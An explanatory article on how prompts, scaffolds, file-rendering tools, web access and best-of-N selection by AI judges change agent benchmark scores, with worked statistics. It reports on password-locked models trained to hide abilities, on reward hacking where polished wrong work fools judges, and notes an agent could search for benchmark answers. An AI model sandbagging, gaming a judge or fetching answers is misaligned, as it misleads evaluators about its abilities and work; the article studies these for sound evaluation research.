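# How prompts, tools and best-of-N sampling with AI judges raise agent performance

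## How prompts, scaffolds and repeated attempts change what an agent scores

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or writing a file, sees the result, and carries on until it submits its work. The software around the model, called the scaffold (or harness, in many sources), supplies the instructions and tools, runs the loop, keeps the memory of earlier steps and applies the rule for stopping. A test score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

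Developers can raise an agent's score by training a better model, which is slow and expensive, or by changing what surrounds the existing model. They can tell the agent to check its work, give it tools to view the files it has made, or allow it to fetch web pages. They can also run the whole task several times and use a second language model to pick one result. A single office task can show how these changes work.

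### One task through the loop

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, based on office work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, and each consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable. For example, a sales manager might provide a spreadsheet of the year's orders and ask for a six-slide deck for the board, with a chart of revenue by region.

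The scaffold starts by giving the model the request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The spreadsheet sits in a container, an isolated computing environment where the agent cannot harm anything outside. The model's first output might be a command that prints the first rows of the spreadsheet. The scaffold runs the command and adds the rows to the record of the attempt. The model reads the updated record and writes its next action, perhaps a short program that sums revenue by region. Some steps later, another program writes the slides to a file, the model marks the work as finished, and the scaffold passes the file on for grading.

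An agent may say at the end that it has finished a slide deck when one of the slides is blank. Anthropic's guide therefore separates the transcript, a record of everything the agent did and wrote, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. Automatic tests can check the outcome of programming tasks, but they can't settle whether a deck is good enough for a board. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked professionals from the relevant occupation to compare unlabelled deliverables, some made by agents and some by people.

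### Where each change enters

By default, the agent can barely see the slides it is working on. Its program places each text box by coordinates, and in the code a title that runs off the slide looks much like one that fits.

The standing instructions an agent receives at the start can include a verification prompt, which requires it to inspect the deck before submitting, compare it with the request, fix any problems and inspect it again. The list of available actions can include a rendering tool, which turns each slide into a picture that a model can examine if it accepts images. An agent told to check the layout needs this tool because it can otherwise only reread its own code. It may not use the tool, however, unless the prompt tells it to inspect the deck.

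Many test containers block GET requests, the messages a browser sends to fetch a page. An agent that is allowed to send them can look up an exchange rate missing from a spreadsheet or download a software library it needs. It could also look for the benchmark's answers, which would raise its score without improving its work.

Best-of-N sampling happens outside the loop. The scaffold runs the whole task N times, say four, each time from a fresh copy of the container. The four decks differ because a model picks its words partly at random, and small early differences grow over a long attempt. A judge, which is another language model or a second copy of the same one, then receives the request, the spreadsheet and all four decks and chooses one to submit. The individual attempts are no better than before, so the gain depends entirely on the judge's choice, and judges make mistakes. The task must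 also be safe to repeat, which it isn't if every attempt sends an email to the board. For such actions, the scaffold has to collect proposals first and execute only the one the judge prefers.

### Abilities that a model has and does not use

A model that can spot overlapping text in a picture can still submit a deck with overlapping text. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses two terms that help describe this gap. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the capability. For example, a prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary.

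They trained models to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The same network performed at two very different levels, and an evaluator without the password would have measured only the lower one. Because the researchers hid these abilities on purpose, the experiment does not show how much ability ordinary models leave unused, but it does show that a low score under one prompt is weak evidence of inability. The slide deck case likely has a more ordinary cause, which is that training has left the model with a habit of submitting once the file exists and nothing in the request changes that habit. OpenAI's researchers saw this pattern in their office-work experiment, where GPT-5 seldom looked at its own files until a prompt required it.

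Elicitation means bringing out such abilities. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists strategic prompts, external tools, choosing among several candidate answers, and scaffolds among the techniques. Web access fits the term least well, because the model contributes the skill of searching but the exchange rate comes from outside, much as the dictionary does in the translation example.

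Training is a different method because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that further training of an experimental GPT-5 also improved its results on the office tasks. The distinction is less clear in some of the literature. Greenblatt and colleagues count fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, as elicitation, and found that a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers.

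The effect of longer reasoning within one attempt is harder to isolate. Many models have a setting that controls how much they reason before acting, and Patwardhan and colleagues tested it separately from their changes to the prompt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that a budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) can go into one long attempt or several shorter ones run in parallel. When AISI raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on two software benchmarks rose by about 25%, while on a healthcare benchmark every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI attributes this difference to extra tokens helping most where an agent can check its own work.

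An agent prompted to verify its work may render six slides, inspect them and repair two, which also uses more tokens. Any improvement in its score may come from those extra tokens instead of the prompt. To isolate the prompt's effect, a researcher needs to compare the agent with one that has the same token budget but no instruction to verify.

### The measures

For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the basic figure is pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@N is the share of tasks that at least one of N attempts solves. Take five tasks with four attempts at each:

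| Task | Successful attempts out of 4 |
|---|---|
| A | 4 |
| B | 3 |
| C | 2 |
| D | 1 |
| E | 0 |

Ten of the twenty attempts succeed, so pass@1 is 50%. Four of the five tasks have at least one successful attempt, so pass@4 is 80%. The 30-percentage-point difference is the headroom, the most that perfect selection could add. A judge that chose at random would score 50% on average. A judge that picked a successful attempt for A, B and C but missed the only one for D would score 60%, gaining a third of the headroom. A judge that always picked a wrong attempt when there was one would score 20%, because only task A has no wrong attempts.

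Agents with the same pass@1 can have different pass@4 scores. An agent with a pass@1 of 50% would have a pass@4 of about 94% if it had an even chance of solving every task on each independent attempt, but its pass@4 would also be 50% if it always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest. Repeated attempts therefore have more room to raise the score when an agent succeeds sometimes on many tasks.

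Decks and reports need another measure, the win rate, which is how often graders prefer the agent's work to a human professional's. It can include ties or leave them out. If graders call four decks out of ten better than the human version, one as good and five worse, the win rate is 40% without ties and 50% with them. In Patwardhan and colleagues' results, the 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, their best performer, includes ties, while the 39.0% for GPT-5 in their cost analysis counts only outright wins, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

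### How much a few points mean

A rise from 40% to 45% is a gain of five percentage points, or 12.5% in relative terms, and it is not always clear which figure an announcement uses. On a small benchmark, either figure can come from a few tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used test of command-line work, has 89 tasks, each with a container and automatic tests, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Each task is worth about 1.1 percentage points, so a three-point lead is a difference of fewer than three tasks.

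*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard way to express the uncertainty in a score. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. For an agent that passes half of 89 tasks, the standard error is 5.3 points and the interval runs from roughly 40% to 60%.

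Comparing two scaffolds combines the uncertainty in both scores. If both scores are near 50% and the analyst treats the runs as unrelated, the interval around the difference is about ±15 points. Comparing the results task by task narrows the interval, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both agents. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, Miller's formula gives about ±10 points. Repeated attempts narrow it further. In Miller's worked example, where task difficulty is spread evenly, four attempts per task halve the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds of it, because the remaining third comes from the choice of tasks.

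Even these intervals are approximate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) argues that the usual formula is unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommends Bayesian intervals or methods designed for small samples.

Scores also vary widely between runs and with the computing resources available. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at a set of software repair tasks for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that pass@1 from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic engineers kept the model, harness and tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 fixed and varied only the computing resources. The most generous setup scored 6 points above the strictest, partly because strict memory limits killed attempts midway and partly because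 generous ones allowed more resource-intensive methods. The engineers advise distrusting leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later used the same approach to set resource limits for version 4.0.

### What "cheap" covers

These changes take little compute compared with training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, separated the one-time compute for any extra training from the compute needed for each use. Among the techniques they surveyed, the one-time compute was typically below 1% of that used for the original training. The extra compute per use varied far more. Many techniques added none, while one that had a verifier rate 100 candidate solutions made each use take about 200 times as much compute. The researchers did not estimate human labour.

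Improving the slide deck with these methods requires no training, but it adds running costs and engineering work. Rendered slides add tokens, and checking them lengthens the wait. Four attempts need four containers and about four times the tokens, and the judge then has to read four decks, though running the attempts in parallel adds little delay. Engineers also have to write a useful prompt based on past failures, install the rendering software, and decide which web addresses the container may reach.

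Patwardhan and colleagues report that an average task took an expert 404 minutes, worth $361. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper and 90 times faster, which works out to about 76 cents at 2025 prices and four and a half minutes per attempt. Four attempts would cost around $3, plus the cost of the AI judge. The method is cheap largely because no person compares the four decks, since an expert's review of a single deliverable took 109 minutes and cost $86.

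A person may still have to check the winning attempt. If an expert reviews GPT-5's deliverable and redoes the task whenever it is not better than the human version, the saving shrinks from 474-fold to 1.18-fold. Redoing the task is then the largest expense, and each additional percentage point of win rate saves about $3.61. Three extra attempts cost $2.28, so even a small real gain could pay for them, depending on what the judge costs. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in some occupations could outweigh everything else.

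### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory can show how much an agent's score should rise when a judge of given accuracy chooses among several attempts, and when more attempts stop helping. Finding out how accurate real judges are requires controlled experiments, which hold the model fixed and change one thing. When researchers change the prompt, the network access and the number of attempts together, the result is evidence for the combination but reveals little about the effect of each change.

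Scaffold comparisons run the same model in different complete systems. They come closer to the choice a developer faces and show the scaffold's total effect, but two scaffolds usually differ in so many ways that the cause of a gap is unclear. Repeated trials show whether a gap is larger than the normal variation between runs. Repeating a comparison on newer models tests whether an advantage lasts, since a newer model may check its slides without being told to.

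Audits examine the transcripts, the judge's decisions and the tasks behind a score. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing the defects raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking. Audits can also find scores that are too high, as when a judge approves a slide deck with the wrong revenue figures because the slides look good.

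## What theory says about choosing the best of N attempts with an imperfect judge

Best-of-N sampling fails when every attempt is wrong or when the judge picks a wrong attempt over a right one. Extra attempts reduce the chance that all of them are wrong, but they do not make the judge more accurate. Simple probability shows how many attempts it takes before the judge's mistakes become the main obstacle. The calculation is easiest for pass-or-fail tasks.

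### The ceiling for repeated attempts

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of another. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all N fail with that probability multiplied by itself N times. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds:

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With *p* = 0.5, the ceiling is 93.8% for four attempts and 99.6% for eight.

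Researchers have to estimate *p* from a limited number of attempts. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives answers that are too low on average, so *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard estimator that calculates the share of possible groups of attempts that contain a success. For example, if one of four attempts succeeds, three of the six possible pairs contain the success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. The formula with *p* = 0.25 gives 44%.

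Brown and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts per problem and found that the share of problems solved at least once kept rising, but far more slowly than the formula would give for a typical task. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of fixing any given bug, 27 attempts would have solved 99% of them.

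Extra attempts help less than the average success rate suggests, because tasks differ in difficulty. On a sample of 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be correct on 96% of them (pass@10). Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses the success rates on the individual problems and calculates a pass@10 of 61%. It is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. When many tasks have a success rate close to zero, the share left unsolved shrinks like a power of N, the number of attempts, and halving that share can take four times as many attempts.

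### Adding a judge that makes mistakes

Now let a judge accept correct work with probability *t* and wrong work with probability *f*, its false acceptance rate. An attempt is both correct and acceptable to the judge with probability *pt*, and wrong but acceptable with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. If the scaffold submits one of the accepted attempts at random, the chance that it is right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

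This expression does not depend on N. More attempts make the judge more likely to accept something, but they do not change the share of accepted work that is right. In terms of odds, the judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that an attempt is right by *t*/*f*. If the judge is twice as likely to accept a right attempt as a wrong one, even odds become two to one, regardless of the number of attempts.

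The success rate at a given N also depends on what the scaffold does when the judge rejects everything. Iyengar counts that case as a failure. Writing *s* for the share of attempts the judge accepts, *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*, the success rate is then the limit above multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)^N. A scaffold that has to submit something can pick one of the rejected attempts at random, which does slightly better:

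success = p + [p(1 − p)(t − f) / s] × [1 − (1 − s)^(N − 1)]

With one attempt, the second bracket is zero and the success rate is *p*, as expected when the judge has no choice to make.

Suppose the agent makes four attempts, each with a 50% chance of being right (*p* = 0.5), and the judge accepts 80% of right attempts (*t* = 0.8) and 40% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.4). The judge then accepts 60% of all attempts, and two thirds of those are right. It rejects all four with probability 0.4^4, or 2.6%. In the other 97.4% of cases, the submitted attempt is right two thirds of the time, which contributes 65.0 percentage points to the success rate. When all four are rejected, one is picked at random and is right a quarter of the time, which adds 0.6 points. The total is 65.6%, which is 15.6 points better than a single attempt and about a third of the possible 50-point gain. Unlimited attempts would raise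 it by only another 1.1 points, to 66.7%.

A stricter judge can do better even if it rejects much correct work. A judge with *t* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1 has the same difference between its two acceptance rates as the lenient judge, and the same 60% success rate with two attempts. With four attempts its success rate reaches 71.9%, and its limit is 83.3%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) explain in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a scaffold can make up for a wrongly rejected solution by trying again, but this does not expose a wrongly accepted one.

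Strict judging requires spare attempts. When Iyengar filtered single attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a larger set of bug reports, the share solved fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge discarded some correct fixes and there were no other attempts to replace them.

A scaffold can also run the attempts one at a time and stop at the first one the judge accepts. Under these assumptions the success rate is the same, because the first accepted attempt is on average as good as any other accepted attempt. In the worked example this takes 1.6 attempts on average instead of four, but the user may wait longer for the result.

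### Why uneven tasks shrink the gain

Suppose half of the tasks are easy for the agent (*p* = 0.9) and half are hard (*p* = 0.1). Pass@1 is still 50%, and the judge still has *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.4, but the gain from selection is much smaller.

| Attempts | Equal tasks: pass@N | Equal tasks: judge's choice | Mixed tasks: pass@N | Mixed tasks: judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
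| 2 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 53.6% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 55.7% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 66.6% | 78.5% | 56.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 56.5% |

A judge can only help when a batch contains both right and wrong attempts. A batch of four contains both 87.5% of the time when *p* = 0.5, but only 34.4% of the time when *p* = 0.9 or *p* = 0.1. On the easy tasks (*p* = 0.9), all four attempts are usually right, so the success rate rises only from 90% to 94.7%. On the hard tasks (*p* = 0.1), all four are usually wrong, and when one is right, the judge still has a 40% chance of accepting each of the other three. The success rate therefore rises only from 10% to 16.7%. Even with unlimited attempts, 82% of the work that the judge accepts on hard tasks would be wrong.

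Forecasting the gain for a real agent therefore requires several attempts at each task, to measure how much its success rate varies between tasks.

### When a wrong answer is worse than none

So far a wrong submission has counted the same as no submission. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a board would rather receive no slide deck than one with the wrong revenue figures. Stroebl and colleagues studied this case with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They let a model retry until its program passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, which served as the judge, and then used a much larger set of tests to check whether the program was correct. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one that passed the ordinary tests incurred a fixed penalty, and giving up earned zero.

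With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models plotted, even though the computation was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

Later attempts were riskier because the tasks still unsolved by then tended to be the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two kinds of task, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The model solves easy tasks, 58% of the total, with probability 0.87 and hard tasks, the other 42%, with probability 0.13. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. The chance that a task is hard rises from 42% to 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. As a result, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does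 good, the third attempt has a negative expected value.

This is a good reason for a scaffold to hand the task to a person after a few rejections. In the earlier example, a deck picked at random from four rejected ones would be right only a quarter of the time.

### Overoptimization

If a judge's error rates are fixed, extra attempts may fail to raise the success rate, but they cannot lower it. Many judges, however, score every attempt, and the scaffold submits the one with the highest score. The result then depends on how reliable the judge is on the attempts it scores highest, and a larger N tends to produce attempts with even higher scores. If some of these are overrated, true quality can fall while the judge's scores continue to rise, which is called overoptimization or reward hacking.

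Suppose half of an agent's decks are right, 49% are wrong in ways the judge always notices, and 1% have wrong figures behind charts so polished that the judge ranks them above everything else. The judge is right about 99% of the decks, and it picks a right one whenever the batch contains at least one right deck and no polished failures. The success rate for N attempts is then 0.99^N − 0.49^N, which is 90% for four attempts and peaks at 93% for six. With 100 attempts it falls to 37%, because there is a 63% chance that the batch contains a polished failure.

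Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with reward models, which are language models trained on comparisons between responses to give each response a score. Collecting enough human opinions would have been too expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for the truth. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, had these choose the best of *n* responses, and checked the choices against the large model's scores. The true score first rose and then fell, following the curve

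true score = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here *d* measures how far selection moves the submitted responses from the model's ordinary ones, and the constants α and β depend on the judge. The researchers chose this curve using *n* up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with *n* up to 60,000. Judges with more parameters or more training data performed better. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

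Because *d* grows very slowly with *n*, the eventual fall in true score is less of a concern than the curve suggests for anyone who makes a handful of attempts. If the true score peaked at *n* = 100, for instance, four attempts would give about two thirds of the maximum gain, and 1,000 attempts would still give 92% of it.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of judge error. The first is random noise. The highest-scoring attempt in a batch tends to be lucky as well as good, and if true quality and noise vary equally, only half of the apparent improvement is real. Under simple assumptions about the noise, though, the real improvement keeps growing as N increases, so noise alone does not explain a decline in true quality. A decline requires the second kind, systematic error on unusual work. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which could be true of the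 answers it was trained on, and keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping.

These experiments tested single written responses and used another model's opinion in place of the truth. An agent also produces files, which give a judge more to check but can also mislead it. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the judge, which the models they tested could not do.

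### How many attempts to make

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that much of the theory of best-of-N sampling assumes an accurate judge. More recently, researchers have dropped that assumption and studied what the best possible method of choosing would be.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses a judge whose scores have a known average squared error on the agent's ordinary attempts. It proves that the results of best-of-N sampling can get worse once N passes a critical value. This can happen even when the average error is small, because mistakes about rare attempts hardly affect the average, but a large N makes such attempts more likely to turn up. The paper also shows that no method can entirely avoid the harm from the judge's errors. In the worst case, the shortfall grows with the square root of both this error and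 a coverage term, which is large when the agent seldom produces the kind of work that a very good agent would. The paper proposes an alternative method that discounts high scores on unusual responses. On grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N sampling rose and then fell as N increased, while the accuracy of the alternative method levelled off.

A year later, Block reached a more favourable view of best-of-N sampling. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that squared error is a poor measure of a judge that only has to rank attempts, because multiplying all its scores by ten changes the squared error but not its choices. They instead count how often the judge puts two ordinary attempts in the wrong order, and they measure success by win rate, with a tie counting as half a win. By these measures,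 best-of-N sampling is optimal if N is tuned. Too large an N still leads to reward hacking, and they offer a variant that provably avoids it.

Win rate is also the measure for office work, but the main result concerns wins against the same model's ordinary output. Sriraman and Block extend that result to other opponents similar enough to the model. Whether a human professional's slide deck is similar enough is an open question.

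In both papers, developers still have to tune N, which requires some tasks with known answers. Iyengar's method uses a pilot, typically of 8 to 64 attempts per task, to estimate how difficulty and the judge's errors vary, and then chooses the number of attempts and how strict the judge should be. On new tasks, it came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model or always judging as much as possible, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

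A developer who trains the judge can also delay the decline by collecting more comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a law that relates the number of comparisons to how far selection can safely go. The law closely fitted their experimental results.

### Choosing each action instead of each attempt

A scaffold can also use the judge at each step of an attempt. The model proposes several actions, the judge picks one, and the scaffold executes only that one. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, work out when this improves an agent.

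Their condition uses the *advantage* of an action. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of finishing its slide deck correctly if it carries on as usual. If it first compares its revenue totals with the spreadsheet and then carries on as usual, its chance is 60%, so that action has an advantage of +10 points. Writing the slides straight away might lower the chance to 45%, an advantage of −5 points. Proposition 2 of the paper states that an agent with a judge does at least as well as the same agent without one if

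average advantage of the chosen actions ≥ 0

where the average covers the situations that the agent reaches *with the judge choosing*. The judge may make bad choices in some situations as long as its good ones outweigh them.

If only success at the end of a run counts, the total change in the success rate is the expected sum of the advantages along the run. A judge that gains a quarter of a percentage point per step therefore raises the success rate by 10 points over 40 steps, and one that loses as much per step lowers it by 10 points.

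The condition is hard to check by replaying old transcripts, because they contain only situations that the agent reached without the judge. Even if the judge usually prefers the better action in those situations, it may steer the agent towards an unfamiliar tool and then choose badly among the commands for using it. The advantage of an action also depends on what this particular agent will do next, so a clever first step can have a negative advantage if the agent cannot follow it up.

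Choosing actions can produce attempts that the agent would hardly ever have made alone, so it can raise pass@N itself, which choosing among finished attempts cannot do. Choosing actions also needs only one copy of the environment, so it can work on a user's own computer, where nobody can run the task four times and keep the best result. The judge has to predict what a command will do, though, whereas a judge of finished attempts can look at the files. Bhandari and colleagues found improvements from choosing actions, but they tested only judges that were stronger models than the agent.

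### Where the assumptions fail

Independence between attempts is the easiest assumption to defend for a single task, because each attempt starts from a fresh container. It does not hold across a whole benchmark, because a failed attempt is evidence that the task is hard or the request is easy to misread, and the next attempt will probably have the same problem.

Adding a second model has limited benefit because models tend to struggle with the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, on the MATH problems. Mixing the two added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent. A very large and varied pool of attempts can still include a success on almost every task. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, pooled attempts from the whole Terminal-Bench 2.0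 leaderboard and found at least one success on 98.9% of the tasks, though a developer would need a very reliable judge to pick out the successful attempts.

The judge's error rates also vary with the task, and averaging them can badly distort a forecast. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Iyengar used average error rates to predict the gain from nine judge calls instead of one, with 64 attempts per question. The predicted gain was 10.0 points, but the actual gain was 4.8. Using each question's own error rates gave a prediction of 4.6.

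A judge's error rates also change with the agent it judges, so a developer who upgrades the agent's model has to measure them again. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found that judges accepted a larger share of failed code when more capable agents wrote it. Iyengar reports the same pattern for the HumanEval tests, which let through 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

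This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more false positives, because they measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. A weak model writes so many wrong programs that this share can be higher than a strong model's even if the tests accept only a small fraction of them. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept all correct programs. With Iyengar's error rates, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

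A majority vote among several judges would remove most mistakes if the judges erred independently, but a plausible wrong answer tends to fool many of them at once. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. Voting raises the limit on a task only if it raises *t*/*f*, the ratio of the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine increased the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. This slightly lowered the ratio, and final success hardly changed. On GPQA, the extra votes helped because they reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

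## Experiments with checking instructions, file rendering and network requests

OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-5 was losing comparisons with human professionals partly because of obvious faults in its files. They made three changes at once: a prompt required GPT-5 to check its work, the container allowed GET requests, and a second copy of GPT-5 chose the best of four attempts. The win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Other researchers have since tested checking instructions without the other two changes, which helps show how much the instructions can contribute.

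### How the GDPval comparison worked

Patwardhan and colleagues ran the comparison on the 220 published GDPval tasks, five from each of the 44 occupations. Graders compared unlabelled deliverables and explained each choice in writing, and one comparison took over an hour on average. For the main results, each model attempted each task three times and three graders assessed each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable habits. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, for example, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

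In the October 2025 preprint, Patwardhan and colleagues report that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. The later conference version drops that statement and breaks down the graders' reasons. Graders faulted about 6% of GPT-5's deliverables for broken formatting or unusable files, about 10% for missing content or the wrong file type, and 2% for factual errors. Formatting was still an obvious target for improvement, since GPT-5's deliverables had broken formatting about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.1's.

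### The prompt and the five checks

The first part of the prompt sets rules to prevent known faults. It bans the non-breaking hyphen, a character that looks like an ordinary hyphen but displays badly on some computers. It requires widely available fonts and allows only LibreOffice, a free office suite, for making PDFs. It also limits the message accompanying the files to four sentences.

The second part requires five checks before the agent submits:

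1. Convert every visual file into images, one for each page or slide.
2. Look at each image for text or graphics that are cut off, overlapping, distorted, blank or hard to read.
3. Write programs that search for blank pages, overlaps and content beyond the edge of the page, and that check any page limit.
4. Summarise what the request asks for and match it to the parts of the deliverable that provide it.
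5. Open the final files to make sure that they work and that there are no extra ones.

If a check reveals a formatting fault, the agent has to fix it and repeat all five steps, which is useful because repairs can cause new faults. For instance, enlarging a chart to make its labels readable may make it cover the text below.

In the board slide deck example, the second step could reveal a title that runs off the slide, and the fourth that the deck has five slides instead of six. None of the steps requires the agent to recalculate the revenue figures, so a neat chart with wrong numbers could pass all five steps.

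Allowing GET requests probably mattered most for downloading files and software, because OpenAI's models already had a web search tool in the main GDPval runs. It may also have helped the agents follow the prompt's instruction to install LibreOffice if it was missing.

### What changed

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that inspected their files as images | 15% | 97% |
| PDFs with black squares | over half | none |
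| PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors | 86% | 64% |
| Win rate against professionals | – | 5 points higher |

The paper does not specify whether the 5 points include ties.

The ban on unusual characters and fonts in the first part of the prompt may have been enough to remove the black squares without any inspection, since software often shows a square in place of a character that the font lacks. The PowerPoint result is better evidence of the limits of inspection. Nearly all the agents looked at their files, yet almost two thirds of the presentations still had serious errors. An agent can miss a fault in a picture of a slide, or see it and fail to repair it.

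The size of the overall gain is also uncertain. With one comparison per task and a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, Miller's formula gives a 95% interval of about ±6.5 points around the difference. Nine comparisons per task, as in the main runs, would narrow the interval.

### Which change deserves the credit

Patwardhan and colleagues credit the 5-point gain to prompting in their text, but to prompting and scaffolding together in their figure caption. The conference version keeps both statements and does not separate the effects. It adds that more reasoning effort raised GPT-5's results by up to 6.1 points, about as much as the three changes combined. Their conference poster lists the 5-point gain under reasoning, prompting and scaffolding together.

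If each attempt without the new prompt has a 15% chance of including a visual inspection, and the four attempts are independent, at least one of the four would include an inspection 48% of the time. Even a judge that always chose such an attempt could not have raised the figure to 97%, so the prompt must have caused most of the increase.

Selection by the judge could, however, explain part of the fall in PowerPoint errors from 86% to 64%. If 86% of attempts have a serious error and the attempts are independent, all four have one only 55% of the time, so a perfect judge could have reduced the error rate to 55% without any change to the prompt. That figure is idealized, because real judges are imperfect and real attempts are not fully independent. The paper does not specify whether the researchers counted errors before or after the judge chose.

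Choosing among attempts with even a weak judge could also explain the higher win rate. If GPT-5 had a 39% chance of winning on every task, a judge that accepted 57% of winning attempts and 45% of losing ones would add 5 percentage points by choosing among four attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the judge would have to be more accurate than this to add as much.

The contribution of the GET requests is also unknown. Most GDPval tasks come with the material they need, but a few strictly require the internet, such as finding and downloading music. The automated grader cannot handle these tasks. The researchers list only 12 of the 220 tasks as unsuitable for the grader, three of them because they involve other programming languages, so at most nine can strictly require the internet. If GPT-5 lost all nine without GET requests and won all nine with them, the requests would account for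 4 of the 5 points. The published results cannot rule out this extreme case, but the true contribution was probably much smaller.

A full test of three changes needs eight conditions, one for each combination. At the paper's estimate of $86 per expert review, nine comparisons per task would cost about $170,000 per condition.

Testing each change only on its own could miss interactions between them, though it would take fewer tests. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) reports an example with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. On one group of tasks, a new scaffold and a higher reasoning setting each raised the average score by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and together they raised it by 0.099. On another group, the combination scored below the baseline. The agent had previously completed the final step on three or four of 25 tasks, but with both changes it completed that step on none.

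### What five points are worth

Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the time saved in the same way as the cost, by assuming that a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task unless the model wins:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here *M* is the model's working time (about 4.5 minutes), *R* is the review time (109 minutes), *H* is the time a professional needs to do the task alone (404 minutes), and *w* is the win rate without ties. GPT-5's win rate is 39%, which gives an expected time of 360 minutes, so the professional works 1.12 times as fast as without the model.

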